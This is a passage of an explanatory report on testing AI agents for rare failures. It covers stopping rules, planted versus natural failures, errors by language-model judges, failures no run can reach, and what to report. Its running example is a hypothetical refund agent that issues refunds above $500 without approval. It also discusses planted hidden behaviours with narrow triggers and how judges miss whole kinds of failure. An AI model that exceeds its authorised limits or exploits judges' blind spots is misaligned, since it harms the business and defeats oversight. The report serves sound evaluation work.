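The company should fix the number of runs in advance and count every search it starts. If the agent has the hardest kind of failure to find, a search of 1,000 runs finds nothing 37% of the time, so a tester who keeps making small changes to the generator and starting again would get a search that finds nothing in fewer than three tries on average. If the search finds a failure and the engineers repair it, the count goes back to zero, because the repaired agent is a different system with its own θ.

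### When another run stops paying

A fixed miss probability does not account for the resources the runs use. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) recounts that in 1988 Dalal and Mallows treated software testing as a trade-off between the cost of testing and the expected loss from the remaining faults. Boender and Rinnooy Kan make the same trade-off for restarts by penalising missed optima.

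For a failure search, let ρ be the probability, before any runs, that a failure exists, and let M(n) be the average miss probability. After n empty runs, the chance that the next run finds a failure is

ρ[M(n) − M(n + 1)] / [1 − ρ + ρM(n)].

Another run is worth making if its chance of finding a failure, multiplied by the loss that finding it would prevent, exceeds the cost of the run. Each run that finds nothing lowers this chance for the next, so once a run isn't worth its cost, later runs aren't either. The table assumes a 50% chance, before any runs, that the agent has a failure.

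| Loss from a missed failure, as a multiple of the cost of a run | Empty runs before stopping | Chance of missing a failure that exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 110 | 41% |
| 10,000 | about 1,100 | 11% |
| 100,000 | about 3,500 | 1% |

The company's 3,000 runs make sense if missing a failure would cost it at least 61,000 times as much as a run. The rule stops sooner when a failure is less likely to exist. If missing a failure would cost 100,000 times as much as a run, but the starting chance that one exists is only 5%, the rule stops after about 600 runs instead of 3,500.

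These figures assume that no failure has a θ below 0.001. If some failures could have a lower θ, later runs are more useful than the rule suggests.

### Are planted failures as hard to find as natural ones?

Software testers have long planted bugs and used the share they catch to estimate how many real bugs remain. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that this method assumes planted and real bugs are equally hard to detect, and asks how anyone could ensure that for a neural network.

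The assumption failed badly in the largest of these experiments. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 CPU-years in total on programs with planted bugs. The fuzzers found none of the 50 documented natural bugs in the same programs. The planted bugs tended to lie close to code that the fuzzers reached easily.

Many of the planted bugs had a simple trigger, in which four bytes of the input had to match a fixed value. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of the 861 bugs on its own and 655 with a list of constants extracted from each program. The list often contained the value that triggered the bug, so this improvement is weak evidence of how well AFL would find natural bugs.

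*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a smaller gap when 12 language models reviewed code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 bugs that other language models had made by accident, but only 9 of 504 that came from a single deliberate edit. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) replaced the planted faults in a standard collection because they were too easy, with tests detecting them 60% of the time on average.

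Other evidence suggests the opposite, that planted faults can be harder to find than real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes earlier experiments in which hand-planted faults made tests look worse at finding real faults than they were, while carefully selected small edits were a good guide. In *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020), planted faults within a single Java class often corrupted the program's internal state without any visible effect, but this was rare among 386 real faults. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that planted behaviour with a narrow trigger often goes undetected in language models because it stays dormant on ordinary inputs.

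The difficulty of finding a planted failure depends mostly on who planted it and how. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the failures they planted in language models may be easier to find than natural ones, because they explicitly trained each behaviour into a model and such training changes only a small part of it.

A tester can allow for this by recalculating the miss probability with lower values of θ. If natural failures were ten times as hard to hit as the company's planted ones, 3,000 runs would miss 26% of the natural failures instead of 1.7%. Reducing the miss rate to 1.7% again would take about 30,000 runs.

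Planting more kinds of failure also helps. Suppose the natural failure and the planted ones are random draws from the same population. With three planted kinds, there is a one in four chance that the natural failure is harder to hit than all of them. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 planted kinds.

Natural failures can also distort the calibration. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) reports accidents in around a third of runs even with no planted fault. A run could therefore appear to have found a planted fault when something else caused the crash. The company should also run its search on the unaltered agent and check that the planted failure caused each calibration hit.

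### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the company also wants to know whether the agent ever misleads customers about their legal rights. No log records that, so a language model has to judge each run's final answer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a search of 3,000 runs will produce three false alarms on average, even if the agent never misleads customers.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the share of answers a judge flags. If a share p of answers is bad, and the judge flags a share r of those and a share f of the rest, it flags rp + f(1 − p) in total. When p and f are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged answers are false alarms. The proportion can be much higher. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested models that look for fabricated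 citations, reports that if 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine.

Solving the formula for p corrects a measured failure rate, but it can't show whether a particular answer is a real failure, so someone still has to read the flagged answers.

Attack tests that stop at the first flagged answer are especially prone to false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that an attack worked. Its human labellers checked 6,642 answers, and several common judges did little better than chance on them. But another judge had already flagged every answer in the set, so it probably contains a far larger share of difficult cases than a random sample would.

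The judge can also miss real failures. When Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used a language model to judge formal descriptions of programming tasks, it accepted 49 of 191 that concrete tests had shown to be wrong. The effect on a restart search depends on whether such errors are random:

- If the judge overlooks each failure at random 26% of the time, every θ falls by 26%. The average miss probability after 3,000 runs rises from 1.7% to 3.6%, and more runs can make up the difference.
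- If it never recognises 26% of the kinds of failure, the average miss probability is 27%, and no number of runs can bring it below 26%.

Mahmud's results suggest that many errors are of the second type. When three models each reviewed the same code five times, each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of items, and majority voting didn't improve accuracy. Using several different judges may not help much either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

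When a weak judge finds no failures, that is therefore little evidence that there are none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of defects, and concludes that when it reports a rate of zero, nobody can bound the true rate without human labels. The company can test its own judge by giving it answers from the planted failures and having people read a random sample of the answers it passed.

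### Failures that no run can reach

If the refund agent breaks its limit only when customers write in Spanish and the generator writes only in English, θ is zero. If the search cannot find a share s of possible failures, the average miss probability is s + (1 − s)M(n). With s = 10%, 3,000 runs miss 11.5% of failures on average, and an unlimited number would still miss 10%.

The tests by Agarwal and colleagues show that such a gap can remain even after the curve has levelled off. They asked language models to write a formal specification of the valid inputs and correct outputs for each of 581 programming tasks. They checked each specification with an average of 234 tests, which covered valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. Then they calculated how many faulty specifications fewer tests would have caught, using the same formula as for the company's calibration runs.

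The first few dozen tests of each type caught most of the faulty specifications. After about 25 to 50, the detection curve entered a "long, shallow tail". A mixture of easy and hard faults produces this shape. If a specification fails 10 of 80 tests, 25 tests chosen at random from the 80 will catch it 98% of the time. If it fails only one, they will catch it 31% of the time.

The fault detection rate covers only specifications that failed at least one available test. If no test reveals a specification's fault, that specification counts as correct, so the flat part of the curve doesn't show that few faults remain.

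When the tests included only valid inputs and correct outputs, 76.6% of the specifications by one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs, mostly from competitors' attempts to break each other's programs, reduced this to 57.8%. More valid examples could not have revealed the additional faults, because a specification whose only fault is accepting too much passes every valid test.

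The company should therefore use some of its budget for a second search with a different generator and different moves, and ask people who designed neither search to plant the failures. The second search can be worth including even if it is weaker on average. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator the results of another auditing program, the investigator's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but it identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17.

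### What to report

If the search for unauthorised refunds finds nothing, the company's report should contain at least the following:

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Failure | A refund above $500 without approval, according to the payment log |
| System | The agent's version, settings and tools, with no changes during the search |
| Starting distribution | The message generator and its instructions, with independent draws |
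| Run length | Up to 20 rewrites, and the average number actually used |
| Number of runs | 3,000 planned, 3,000 completed, no failures, and a list of any earlier searches |
| Repeats | For example, 240 different outcomes, 60 of which came up once |
| Calibration | 1,000, 100 and 10 hits in 10,000 runs on each of three planted failures |
| Implied bound | θ below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence |
| Average miss probability | 1.7%, or 26% if natural failures are ten times as hard to hit |

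Readers can use the repeats to calculate the Good–Turing estimate, which here is 60/3,000, or 2%. The company also has to explain how it decided that two outcomes were the same. In fuzzing, it often isn't obvious whether two crashes have the same cause, and *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this as one reason why 300 hours without a discovery reveal so little about the remaining vulnerabilities.

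If a judge decides what counts as a failure, the report should also include the judge's measured error rates and the number of flagged answers that people confirmed. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, presents such results in a sensible order. It first reports the violations that a program could verify and the judge's unadjusted estimate, then gives the estimate corrected for judge errors as a sensitivity analysis.

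With these entries, the company can state that 3,000 runs of this search found no unauthorised refund, and that 3,000 runs would have found each of the planted failures at least about 95% of the time. The 0.1% limit on θ doesn't apply to the share of real customer conversations that end in an unauthorised refund.
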